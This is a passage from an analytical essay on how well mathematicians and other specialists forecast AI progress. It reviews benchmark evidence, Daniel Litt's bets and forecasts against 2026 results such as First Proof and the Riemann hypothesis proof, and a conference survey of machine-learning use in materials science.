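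There is also evidence that abilities transfer. Epoch AI reported in August 2026 that models had improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game on which developers are unlikely to have trained them. Models were also nearly as good at rebuilding software in rare programming languages as in common ones. But both results show transfer between tasks of the same kind, and nobody has shown how far such transfer extends to work whose quality is hard to check. Researchers also disagree about how many underlying abilities the scores reflect. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found one.

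For a forecast of the next year or two, it may matter less than it seems which of the two worlds we are in. As long as developers can afford to work on everything at once, most scores will keep rising together in either world. The forecasts would differ if the money ran short, or in fields too small to attract it.

### Jagged intelligence

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. One of her examples is a problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The answer is 190. Researchers at Apple added that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, which doesn't affect the answer, and found that models did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this. Mitchell also warns against giving AI systems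 exams meant for people. A bar exam is a reasonable test of a human lawyer partly because human candidates haven't memorised thousands of books.

Mitchell's account is compatible with Epoch AI's correlations, because scores on two kinds of questions can rise together even if one stays much lower than the other. Suppose an older model scores 60% on graduate science questions and 20% on everyday puzzles, and a newer one scores 90% and 50%. Both scores rise by 30 points, but both models are much better at the science questions, which most people find harder. Someone who knew only the science scores could correctly predict that the puzzle score would rise, but would badly overestimate how high it was.

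The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had trouble placing people on the same scale as AI models. We can safely assume that a person who can solve a doctoral chemistry problem can also answer a common-sense question about where things are in a room, but we can't assume this of an AI model. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people ranked above experts, and the lab had to drop eight benchmarks to get a sensible order. Missing data caused part of the problem, because average people had mostly taken common-sense tests and experts had mostly taken science tests.

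A model's results in one area can help to predict its results in a similar one, so Mitchell's claim is too strong if it means that they never do. But it is right about the mistake a specialist is most likely to make, which is to assume that an AI system's abilities go together as a person's do. A chemist can assume that a person with a brilliant grasp of reaction mechanisms also knows not to heat a sealed flask, but has to check whether an AI system does.

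The unevenness can be just as large within one job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that coding agents working on the company's own AI research completed 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs without help, but only 35% in launching them and 25% in writing the code that serves models to users. An AI researcher who checked only the monitoring would overestimate how much of the job the agents can do.

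### Levels and rates of improvement

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares how good AI was in different fields and how fast it was improving in each. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated time horizons mostly from existing benchmarks, then calculated how long the horizons took to double.

| Field | Time horizon, first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
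|---|---|---|
| Software, contest maths, science questions | about 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving cars (Tesla) | measured differently | about 20 months |

A specialist in office automation who tested AI in early 2025 would have found it very poor, and a programmer would have found it impressive. Both would have been right, but closing the 50-fold gap between their fields takes between five and six doublings, or only about 23 months if each takes four months. At the pace of self-driving cars, the same improvement would take more than nine years. A field's doubling time is therefore much more useful for forecasting than its current level.

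Later results suggest that AI did keep improving quickly at computer use. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported a score of 78.7% on a revised version of OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks in METR's comparison. Computer science students who didn't know the software had scored 72% on the original version.

METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but it could examine only a few fields, mostly ones where AI was already fairly good. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, were almost absent. The method also assumes that longer tasks are harder, which is not always true. Models did about as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones, so METR could not give a meaningful time horizon for video. Newer models are hard to measure even in software. METR's *Task-Completion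 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The GDPval benchmark covers far more occupations, 44 across nine sectors of the American economy. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience create the tasks from their own work. Other experts compare an AI system's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's work won or tied in 84.9% of comparisons, against 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best model in an earlier round scored about 74%.

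GPT-5.5 is no longer the newest model, but there are no published figures of this kind for its successors. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* ranks newer models on GDPval tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1,866 points and two others within ten points. These are Elo scores, which compare models only with each other and don't measure how often any of them would beat a professional.

GDPval amounts to a large set of spot checks done blind, and it is good evidence that AI's progress is not confined to mathematics and code, but it doesn't show that AI can do 85% of the work in those occupations. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, a benchmark from November 2026, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12.0%. Both benchmarks include law, finance and software, but GDPx has much harder tasks and a different scoring rule, so quoting either number could mislead people about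 how good AI is at law. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), who built GDPx, left out government, real estate and insurance because they expect most early AI revenue to come from other fields.

An average over many occupations can also hide different rates of improvement. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, from December 2026, groups GDPval tasks into 19 business departments, such as engineering and marketing. GPT-5.6 beat GPT-5.5 overall, but by more in some departments than in others. The separate versions of Epoch AI's index for maths, software and cybersecurity can't be used to compare rates of improvement because, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the calculation makes all of them rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

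### Crucial cases

Results in some fields reveal more about the rest than others do. The political scientist Harry Eckstein discussed a similar problem in a 1975 essay on how a single case can test a general theory, and he recommended looking for crucial cases. A theory probably fails elsewhere if it fails where it was most likely to succeed, and it probably holds widely if it succeeds where it was least likely to. One of his examples was the sociologist Robert Michels, who argued in 1911 that a few leaders end up controlling every large organisation. Michels studied European socialist parties and found that a few leaders controlled them as well. Because these parties were committed to democracy, they were a harder test of his theory than an army would have been.

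Specialists often reason this way without using the term. Someone who says "If AI were coming for science, it would come to my field first" is treating their own field as the most likely case, so a failure there counts against AI in every science. A forecast like titotal's, which generalizes from materials science to AI as a whole, needs some premise of this kind.

The reasoning is sound if the ranking of fields is right. Suppose AI has failed in chemistry. A chemist believes this rules out success in biology if chemistry is the easier field for AI, and she gives biology a 40% chance if it isn't. If she is 90% sure that chemistry is easier, she should put the chance of success in biology at 4%. If she is only 50% sure, she should put it at 20%, rather than the zero she would reach if she were certain.

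Ranking fields by how early AI will succeed in them is hard, because it requires knowledge of at least two fields and of AI. Specialists in several sciences can each believe that AI will succeed in their own field first, though at most one of them can be right. Materials science has large databases of known crystals, which a materials scientist might see as a reason to expect early success there. But making a compound takes days, and in the A-Lab dispute two groups of experts could not agree on whether the robots had made the claimed compounds. Programmers, by contrast, can often find out in seconds whether their code works.

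People also tend to rank fields by how hard they are for humans. AlphaGo could only play Go, even though Go seemed to demand rare intuition and a program that mastered it might have been expected to manage easier things too.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has made a more testable claim of this kind, that software engineering would be automated before mathematics. The claim would be wrong if mathematics were automated first. If Litt is right, mathematicians should see companies stop needing programmers before their own jobs are automated.

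The evidence so far doesn't settle the order in which fields will be automated, partly because "automated" can mean many things. In METR's 2025 comparison, software and contest maths were in the same range. By May 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, while months later the company's coding agents still failed at three-quarters of the tasks in one part of its software work. These results don't establish that mathematics came first, because they compare the best result in one field with an average in another. A fair comparison would use the same measure for both, such as the share of a typical month's work that AI can complete without help.

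### Is mathematics special?

Many people would rank the two fields differently from Litt, or at least put mathematics among the easiest for AI, because a computer can check the answers. This helps with training as well as grading. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Developers can repeat this millions of times because the marking is automatic, but they have no such program for judging whether a history lecture is good.

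Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the leading score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all of which are weighted heavily towards maths and programming. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

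The fourth measure complicates the story. It comes from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs, and a computer can score those too. Yet progress on it showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not concentrated on training for such conditions. If so, an automatic check helps only where a developer has chosen to use it, which again sounds like the contingent world. (There was only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a change in pace might also have gone unnoticed.)

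In *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, Adam Kucharski disputes a claim he hears from AI startups, that machines which master mathematical reasoning can master intelligence. He points to earlier attempts to run human affairs like mathematics, such as the Prussian legal code of 1794, which had more than 17,000 articles and aimed to cover every possible situation. It left technical terms undefined and gave no answer for many of the cases that came up. Judges were not allowed to rely on earlier decisions, so they had to use their own interpretation. Proof can't settle questions about what is fair or good. Kucharski notes that even in programming, someone has to decide whether a model's assumptions are defensible, and running the program won't settle that.

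This is a good argument against treating an AI's proof of a theorem as evidence that it has sound judgment about law or policy, but a weaker one for expecting AI to be bad at such things. Most GDPval tasks have no provable answer either, and experts still preferred GPT-5.5's work or called it a tie in most comparisons. Where no proof exists, developers can train a model on people's preferences, although people sometimes prefer a wrong answer.

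Litt argues that mathematicians' work is no easier to automate than other work done at a computer. The argument has merit. A proof checker can confirm a proof, but mathematicians also choose which questions to ask, notice connections between subjects and decide which results are worth a colleague's time. Those tasks are as hard to grade automatically as a business plan. Other computer work also has many parts that can be checked automatically, such as whether a program runs or a set of accounts balances.

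Both arguments can be partly right, since Kucharski is mainly discussing what a proof can establish and Litt is discussing a whole job. If proofs are the easiest kind of intellectual work for AI, one more proof is little evidence of AI progress in medicine or law, but a long halt in mathematical progress would be a reason to expect less in every field. If Litt is right, a system that did a mathematician's whole job, including choosing the problems, would be a strong sign that AI would soon do other office work.

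## How well did mathematicians forecast AI in mathematics?

Daniel Litt has also put dates and odds on his opinions about AI, which few specialists do. He works in algebraic geometry and number theory and has been testing language models on mathematics since 2020. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) describes him as generally seen as a sceptic who pushes back at hype. His forecasts are close to what Eckstein called a most likely case, one where expert spot checks should work if they work anywhere. He is careful and changes his mind in public, mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is right, and the outcomes of most of his forecasts were known within two years. If checks like his led to poor forecasts, there is less reason to rely on them in fields where results are harder to judge.

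### The 3:1 bet

In March 2025, Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, that AI would not be writing papers at the level of the year's best by 2030. Besiroglu staked $250. Litt agreed to pay $750 if he lost, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. At those odds, the bet breaks even if AI has a 25% chance of succeeding.

Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, set out the terms of his bet with Litt. By March 2030, AI would have to be able to repeatedly write number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, without detailed guidance and for at most $100,000 of computing each. Litt thought one exceptional feat, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis autonomously, should also count. He would judge the outcome and intended to give Besiroglu the win if it was unclear.

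In February 2026, Litt wrote that he expected to lose. He conceded in early August, days after OpenAI announced its ten results, with more than three and a half years left to run. No AI system had met the terms yet, he told Be Giant, but he thought one would very soon. The outcome of the bet is therefore itself a forecast, made by a judge who had promised to lean against himself. (The price limit, at least, no longer looks like a problem. If OpenAI spent $2,000 on every attempt, it could have tried 500 problems to get its ten results and still have paid only $100,000 for each.)

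The timing of Litt's loss is better evidence about his forecast than the loss itself, since losing one bet doesn't show that 25% was a bad estimate. If he had spread his 25% evenly over the five years, he would have given AI about a 7% chance of succeeding in the first 17 months, and less if he thought success was more likely later. Litt said, "I expected things to move slower than they did."

He had already made a riskier bet in December 2024, when he bet $200 at even odds that nobody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. He lost with six weeks to go, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. But accepting even odds shows only that he thought a proof was less than 50% likely, and almost everyone in 2024 would have agreed.

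### What Litt saw in January 2026

In a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI, Litt said the hardest problems AI could solve were about as hard as a contest question that a strong student might finish in a couple of hours. He thought better elicitation could get a little more out of the models. In algebraic geometry, they mostly looked for something close in the literature and added a step or two of reasoning. When he asked them for ideas on open problems, the answers were almost always nonsense. He said a model told to keep searching for an interesting new example would fail essentially every time.

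He also made several forecasts, some about the Millennium Prize problems. These are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved one by the time he made his forecasts.

| Litt's forecast, January 2026 | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI might settle "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year | It did, and by May it had settled a famous one |
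| About a 25% chance, or a little more, of *Annals*-level AI papers by 2030 | Litt conceded in August |
| AI will solve no Millennium problem autonomously within ten years | OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September |
| Anyone, human or AI, will solve at most one more within ten years | Two fell within ten months |
| 15% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within ten years | Proved in November |

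Litt defined a mildly interesting conjecture as one that somebody had stated in print and cared about, and that ideally someone had spent at least a few hours on. He thought AI might already have settled some. His forecast was right, and it went only slightly beyond what he could already see.

His forecasts about famous problems were much worse. A 15% chance spread evenly over ten years is only about 1.3% for the first ten months. He also expected AI to produce *Annals*-level papers well before it solved any Millennium problem. In August he said AI had not quite produced such papers, and a month later it solved its first Millennium problem.

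### First Proof

Between the January interview and his statement that he expected to lose, Litt watched a better test than any one person could run. In First Proof, eleven mathematicians tested AI on ten problems that they had solved in their research but not published. Most were the size of a lemma, a smaller result proved on the way to a bigger one, and each solution took no more than about five pages. The organisers encrypted their solutions, posted the problems on 5 February 2026 and revealed the answers on 13 February, according to Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026). Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University had started the project because companies' promotional demonstrations didn't match his experience as a mathematician.

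AI systems were supposed to find the proofs without any mathematical ideas from people, but the organisers did not enforce this rule or formally grade the solutions. The Harvard Department of Mathematics reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much the mathematicians running the systems had helped.

Litt expected publicly available models to produce two or three unambiguously correct solutions. OpenAI's model appeared to solve five problems and Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of the six. Each solved some problems the other missed, so together they solved between six and eight. Litt said the performance was better than he had expected.

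A combined total is a generous measure, because two systems with different strengths nearly always solve more together than either does alone. But five or six from a single system is still about twice what Litt predicted.

In Litt's defence, his forecast was about public models, whereas Aletheia is a scaffold that has Gemini draft, check and revise its proofs, and OpenAI used an internal model. Before the contest, the organisers gave public models one attempt at each problem, and the models struggled with many of the problems. Litt was therefore arguably right about public models and wrong about scaffolded ones. This only partly excuses his forecast, because the public usually gets access to a stronger model within months, and anyone with enough money and some programming skill can build a scaffold.

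*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which tested four systems on ten new problems. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were scaffolds that university teams had built around public models. The organisers ran every test themselves, allowed up to 24 hours and gave no help. Thirty expert referees then graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one.

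For seven of the ten problems, at least one system got a passing grade, meaning the referees found its solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor corrections. Two more problems had a solution that might work after major repairs. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, in metric geometry.

About a month earlier, the problems' authors had screened them by giving them to several leading public models with a 30-minute limit. Those models solved none of the ten. The organisers had dropped only two candidate problems at this stage, so they had not reached zero by throwing out everything that the models could do. An author who had written in April that the best available models couldn't solve these problems would have been reporting an honest test. By 1 June, systems with more time, and in most cases a scaffold, had solved most of them. (The screening did leave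 out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so a stronger model may explain part of the difference.)

The combined score hardly changed between February and June, but that doesn't mean progress had stopped, because the new problems allowed longer proofs and had survived screening by newer models, and nobody could give the systems hints.

In the second round, the best system got six or seven of the ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The press made this sound like a disappointment, and Nature concluded that the models had not matched top mathematicians. Whether they did depends on whether the models are compared with one mathematician or with a group of specialists. The ten problems were contributed by 17 people, each working in their own speciality. A single mathematician, however good, given one day to solve ten problems in ten fields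 would probably solve far fewer than six.

The referees found that the systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and skip the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. The systems did best when a problem resembled something already published. Three solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting the proof of an earlier result by the problem's author, and several solutions borrowed his wording without citing him. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, had said in February that AI was "not so good at making a creative leap", and most of what the referees reported fits her description. But one system solved a problem about random processes in a new way that impressed the referees.

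### From May to November 2026

In March 2026, Litt said in The World's *AI is rapidly changing math, and mathematicians are defining their role* (2026) that, as a rule of thumb, AI could do mathematical tasks that a world expert in the area would find easy. A month later, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) said that no single AI result was yet a world-beating breakthrough, though some were good enough for professional journals. Both descriptions were fair at the time but out of date by the end of May.

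On 20 May, OpenAI announced its model's counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture. If n points form a carefully scaled square grid, slightly more than n pairs are exactly one unit apart, about n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c. The c/log log n term shrinks towards zero as n grows, and in 1946 Erdős conjectured that the same was true of the extra exponent for every arrangement. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero, so the ratio of their pair count to the grid's grows without limit as n increases.

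No expert had found this easy. The model used algebraic number theory, which is very different from the grids people had been studying. The blogger stephenvantran (2026) reports that Litt and Bloom were among the nine mathematicians who signed the companion paper. Alberto points out in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that Litt's January comparison with contest problems had held for only four months.

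The next surprise was in algebraic geometry, Litt's own field. In January, he had said that models couldn't find strange examples there. In July, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found one with Claude Fable 5. It was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that send one list of numbers to another by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture stated that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first one.

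OpenAI's ten results followed on 1 August. In September, its model solved the Millennium problem of whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the equations can sometimes "blow up", meaning a flow that starts out smooth can become infinite in a finite time.

This is weaker evidence against the mathematicians' forecasts than the prize suggests, because people were already close to solving the problem. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on a rival proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Martin Hairer said everyone had agreed this would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Litt had also named it in January as one that somebody might plausibly solve. Few specialists,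 however, expected AI to solve it first.

Mathematicians had much less reason to expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 while studying how many prime numbers are below any given size. His zeta function equals zero at certain points. The hypothesis is that all of these points, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on one vertical line. The closer they are to the line, the more evenly the primes are spread out.

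On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library of mathematics certified the statement and the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The night before, someone at a dinner had asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether such a proof was still several years away. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already proved that the zeros could be no more than 3/8 from the line. This was a strong hint that a full proof might be near, because the possible range extends 1/2 on either side, and for more than a century nobody had been able to rule out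 even a thin strip along its edges.

Litt's ideas about the mathematics held up better than his predicted date. In January, he said that a proof should resemble one that André Weil found decades ago for a related problem, in which curves take the place of the whole numbers. But he thought mathematicians had no clear idea how to get from there to the original problem. Alpöge describes his own argument as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's later proof for the same related problem.

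Alpöge also says that he steered Claude towards the right approach before it outpaced him. The proof therefore doesn't strictly refute Litt's forecast that AI would solve no Millennium problem autonomously. OpenAI's result on fluids comes closer to refuting it, since OpenAI's model drafted the 166-page manuscript.

### Tao, Gowers, Buzzard and Bloom

Terence Tao made one of the best early forecasts and one of the worst late ones. In 2023, he wrote that by 2026 AI, used properly, would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. Few people expected this then, when ChatGPT was still failing at arithmetic. The missing citations in First Proof suggest that "trustworthy" was a slight overstatement, but mathematicians did use AI as a research partner in 2026.

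Tao was less accurate about FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched it in November 2024, leading models solved under 2% of the problems, and Tao expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years. In July 2025, Epoch AI added a still harder set, called Tier 4, on which the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, as the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated.

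Tao's worst forecast was about the Riemann hypothesis. About five weeks before Alpöge's announcement, he suggested that a proof needed something beyond current AI and might come in 2050. Reports disagree about how firm this was. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying "maybe 2050", and Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* presents 2050 as a date by which people and AI might prove the hypothesis together. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* gives 2050 as the earliest date to expect a solution. It was probably a loose guess. But Tao had followed AI more closely than almost any other mathematician, and OpenAI had released hundreds of new results earlier that month.

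In Patel's March 2026 interview *Terence Tao*, Tao also expected human–AI teams to dominate mathematics for a lot longer. That forecast is still unresolved. The Riemann proof came from such a team, but Alpöge's description of its last stages raises the question of how long these teams will need humans.

Tim Gowers was more cautious about dates. In July 2024, after a DeepMind system had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, he guessed that AI was still a breakthrough or two short of making mathematicians redundant. OpenAI released its first reasoning model two months later, which may have been one of those breakthroughs. Mathematicians aren't redundant yet, so nothing has proved him wrong, but his forecast is hard to test because he gave a number of breakthroughs rather than a date.

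In December 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London was sure that AI would be passing undergraduate mathematics exams within a year, but he thought it was a big jump from there to the original ideas expected of a doctoral student. He was right about the exams, as several AI systems reached gold-medal standard on the much harder Olympiad problems in July 2025. The jump to original ideas took about ten more months, if the unit distance result counts as one. Buzzard did not say how long he expected the jump to take, so that part of his forecast can't be marked wrong, though many readers would have thought he meant longer. When the Jacobian counterexample appeared, he called it "very exciting", according to Fortune (2026).

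Thomas Bloom is better known for judging claims about AI in mathematics than for predicting when future advances will come. But his choice of 68 hard conjectures for FrontierMath Erdős was a kind of forecast, and most of them were still unsolved after the first AI attempts.

This record of forecasts is skewed, because people share bad misses and lucky hits but not forecasts that were about right. After the Riemann proof, people passed around lists of experts who had said that AI would hit a wall, and one list included Tao's forecast of 2050. In July 2026, a social media user called Myk predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved on 21 November 2026, the day the Lean organisations certified the proof. In the same post, Myk predicted that Gödel's incompleteness theorems would collapse the following February.

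### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Mathematicians who doubted AI could point to a history of overoptimistic forecasts. In 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years, and they were wrong by decades. Litt had this history in mind when he joked in January that "five years" in AI forecasting means soon, and anything longer means somewhere between five years and never.

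Christian Szegedy, then an AI researcher at Google, predicted in 2019 that AI would match or exceed the best human mathematicians at solving problems within a decade. In 2022, he moved the date up to 2026. With a few weeks to go, that looks too optimistic as a claim about every kind of problem. Litt said in August that the models' high-quality work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do", and most of Bloom's conjectures are still open. But believing Szegedy in 2022 would have prepared someone for 2026 far better than believing Tao in October.

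An's *Forward looking* makes a more precise forecast, that by the end of 2026 AI would be better than the median professional mathematician at both writing and checking research-level proofs. The forecast about writing is probably right, at least if the mathematician has to work across many fields. Checking is harder to judge because nobody has published a comparison of AI referees with median human ones. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Nature* that Thang Luong of Google DeepMind hoped AI and mathematicians might jointly win a Fields Medal by 2030, which is still some way off.

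Optimists outside mathematics also failed to foresee the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A week before it, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035. Claude's own estimate of the chance of a proof within 40 days was 0.05%. Mathematicians were therefore not unusually bad at forecasting this, but their expertise gave them no noticeable advantage.

### Which part of the reasoning failed?

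To forecast from a spot check, Litt needed to know what AI could already do, what it still lacked, and how fast it was improving. He made mistakes about all three, some more serious than others.

His assessment of current ability was good for the models he could use but too low for the best systems in existence, as First Proof showed. Outsiders can't easily avoid this error. The unit distance counterexample and the Riemann proof both came from internal models that a mathematician in Toronto couldn't test. Still, companies usually release such models, or better ones, within months, and a lag of a few months can't explain a forecast that is wrong by ten years or more.

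In July 2025, after AI had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, Litt listed the obstacles he thought it still faced in serious research, including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, in a comment that Willison (2025) reposted. He allowed that developers might solve some of these soon, or might have done so already, but wrote that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. By January 2026, he was also waiting for AI to invent useful definitions, develop theories and ask good questions.

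Forecasters who expect a missing ability to hold AI back can be wrong because models acquire it sooner than expected or because they turn out not to need it. Litt told Be Giant that both had happened. Models had acquired some abilities more easily than he expected, and their enormous knowledge could make up for others they still lacked.

His comments in September fit this account. In Li and Litt (2026), *Daniel Litt*, he still found the models weak at intuition, building theories and choosing the right questions, although AI had by then settled the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures. He had listed nearly the same weaknesses in January. He was right about what AI lacked but underestimated how much it could do without those abilities.

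Tao seems to have made a similar assumption. He told Patel in March that mathematicians were pretty sure a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge says he and Claude combined two quite different ideas, which sounds more like a new connection. So Tao may have been right about what the proof needed and wrong to think that AI couldn't supply it. Mathematicians won't know until they understand the proof, and Tao says they have so far learned almost nothing from it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Castelvecchi in May that a year earlier people had suspected language models were fundamentally unable to go beyond their training data. He has an interest in saying so, but the results since then support him.

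Litt's estimate of the rate of change had the least support. When the interviewers asked what he was using to draw his trend line, he answered, "Primarily vibes." One of them suggested that models would saturate FrontierMath by the end of the next year if the trend continued. Litt replied that this was not really relevant to the kind of research he had in mind. Models saturated FrontierMath's Tier 4 within nine months, and the model that completed it had also been producing research.

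He already had the information for a rough trend. As he told The World in March, models had struggled with basic arithmetic two years earlier. By the summer of 2025, they were winning Olympiad gold medals. He changed his forecast within weeks of First Proof, without needing a new theory of what research requires. By March, he was basing it on "the current rate of improvement".

Which error mattered more depends on the forecast. Litt never thought anything ruled out *Annals*-level papers by AI. In 2025, he expected high-quality AI research within a couple of decades, so that bet failed mainly because he misjudged the speed of progress. The assumed obstacles mattered more in his forecast for the Riemann hypothesis. He said in January that AI progress had hardly changed his estimate, because the tasks AI could do were not the ones holding mathematicians back. A forecaster who believes this will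 not change the date even if scores rise quickly.

Five or six of Litt's forecasts failed, most of them because AI improved at research mathematics much faster in 2026 than he expected. If progress had been slower, nearly all of them would have been right. They are therefore better treated as one or two large misses, which are too few to measure his calibration.

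## How well have forecasts from physics, materials science and medicine held up?

Mathematicians and AI systems can test many mathematical ideas by reasoning alone. A chemist has to make the compound, and a hospital has to buy the software, train its staff and work out who is liable for mistakes. Specialists in such fields have an extra reason to expect slow change, and some of their sceptical forecasts have held up better than the mathematicians' did. But "AI won't replace us" can be a forecast about what AI will be able to do, whether people will use it, or how much difference it will make once they do. A specialist who is wrong about AI's abilities can still be right about its use and effects.

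### Surveying a whole field

In the essay on materials science, titotal complains that boosters and sceptics both judge AI by "breaking news", with boosters collecting breakthroughs and sceptics collecting failures. Neither list is a good guide to what AI can do, because promising results often turn out to be impractical and some early failures become useful once people fix them. Titotal proposes taking one field, recording what people there do and don't use AI for, and tracking how that changes.

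Titotal works in computational electronic structure theory, which predicts a material's properties by calculating where its electrons are likely to be. The exact calculation is impossible for anything complex, because the number of terms in the equation grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Researchers mostly use an approximation called density functional theory (DFT), which works with the density of electrons at each point instead of following each electron. DFT replaces part of the exact equation with an approximate formula called a functional. People have tried for decades to improve such methods with machine learning. Titotal therefore writes that if AI takes over materials science, it will take over this field first.

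The survey took place at a conference of about 250 people. Titotal went to all of the roughly 25 invited talks and looked at nearly all 122 posters. About a quarter of the talks were entirely about machine learning, and about a quarter of the posters mentioned it. Language models came up twice, both times as a joke.

This is much better evidence than a list of failures, because titotal counted everything at the conference, including the successes. The main success was simulating how atoms move. Machine learning models trained on many density functional theory (DFT) calculations can estimate the forces between atoms, and the resulting simulations are nearly as accurate as DFT but can cover far longer periods. Some studies that used to need a supercomputer now run on a laptop. All three professors on a panel about AI named these simulations as a promising use.

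The count also missed everyday use of AI. Most people in titotal's office were already using ChatGPT to write simple scripts, but no speaker discussed it, since researchers present their results and not the tools they used. Counting talks therefore measures how many people do research on AI, which can stay flat while the use of AI as a research tool rises steeply. A repeat of the survey would have to ask people what they use, and it would have to be fairly large. If the posters are treated as a sample of the field's research, a quarter of 122 has a 95% interval of about 18% to 33%, so a second count of the same size would detect a doubling but could easily miss a rise to 30%.

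### The functional that gave no answer

Besides A-Lab, titotal's other flop was DM21, a functional that DeepMind trained with machine learning and announced in *Science* in 2021. A DFT program starts from a guess about the electrons, calculates a better one and repeats this until the answer stops changing. Sometimes the answer never settles, which leaves the researcher without a result. Titotal concludes that DM21 "sucks", reporting that it was accurate for about 70% of a wider test set and failed to settle for the other 30%.

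The 30% comes from a narrower test than this suggests. Zhao, Gould and Vuckovic (2024) tried DM21 on 117 reactions involving transition metals, such as iron and chromium, and the calculations failed to settle for 34 of them. DeepMind had trained DM21 on other parts of the periodic table. For 152 atoms and molecules from those parts, every calculation settled with the simplest procedure. Where the transition-metal calculations did settle, DM21's median error was 2.6 kilocalories per mole, slightly lower than the 3.0 of B3LYP, a popular human-designed functional.

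The failures are solid evidence. Zhao and colleagues tried four increasingly robust procedures, the last of which does not use the usual cycle of guesses, so the failures are unlikely to come from how they ran DM21. DM21 was also so slow that one step could take much longer than an entire B3LYP calculation. Titotal was right that chemists who study these metals had little use for DM21, though the test does not show that it was bad at chemistry in general.

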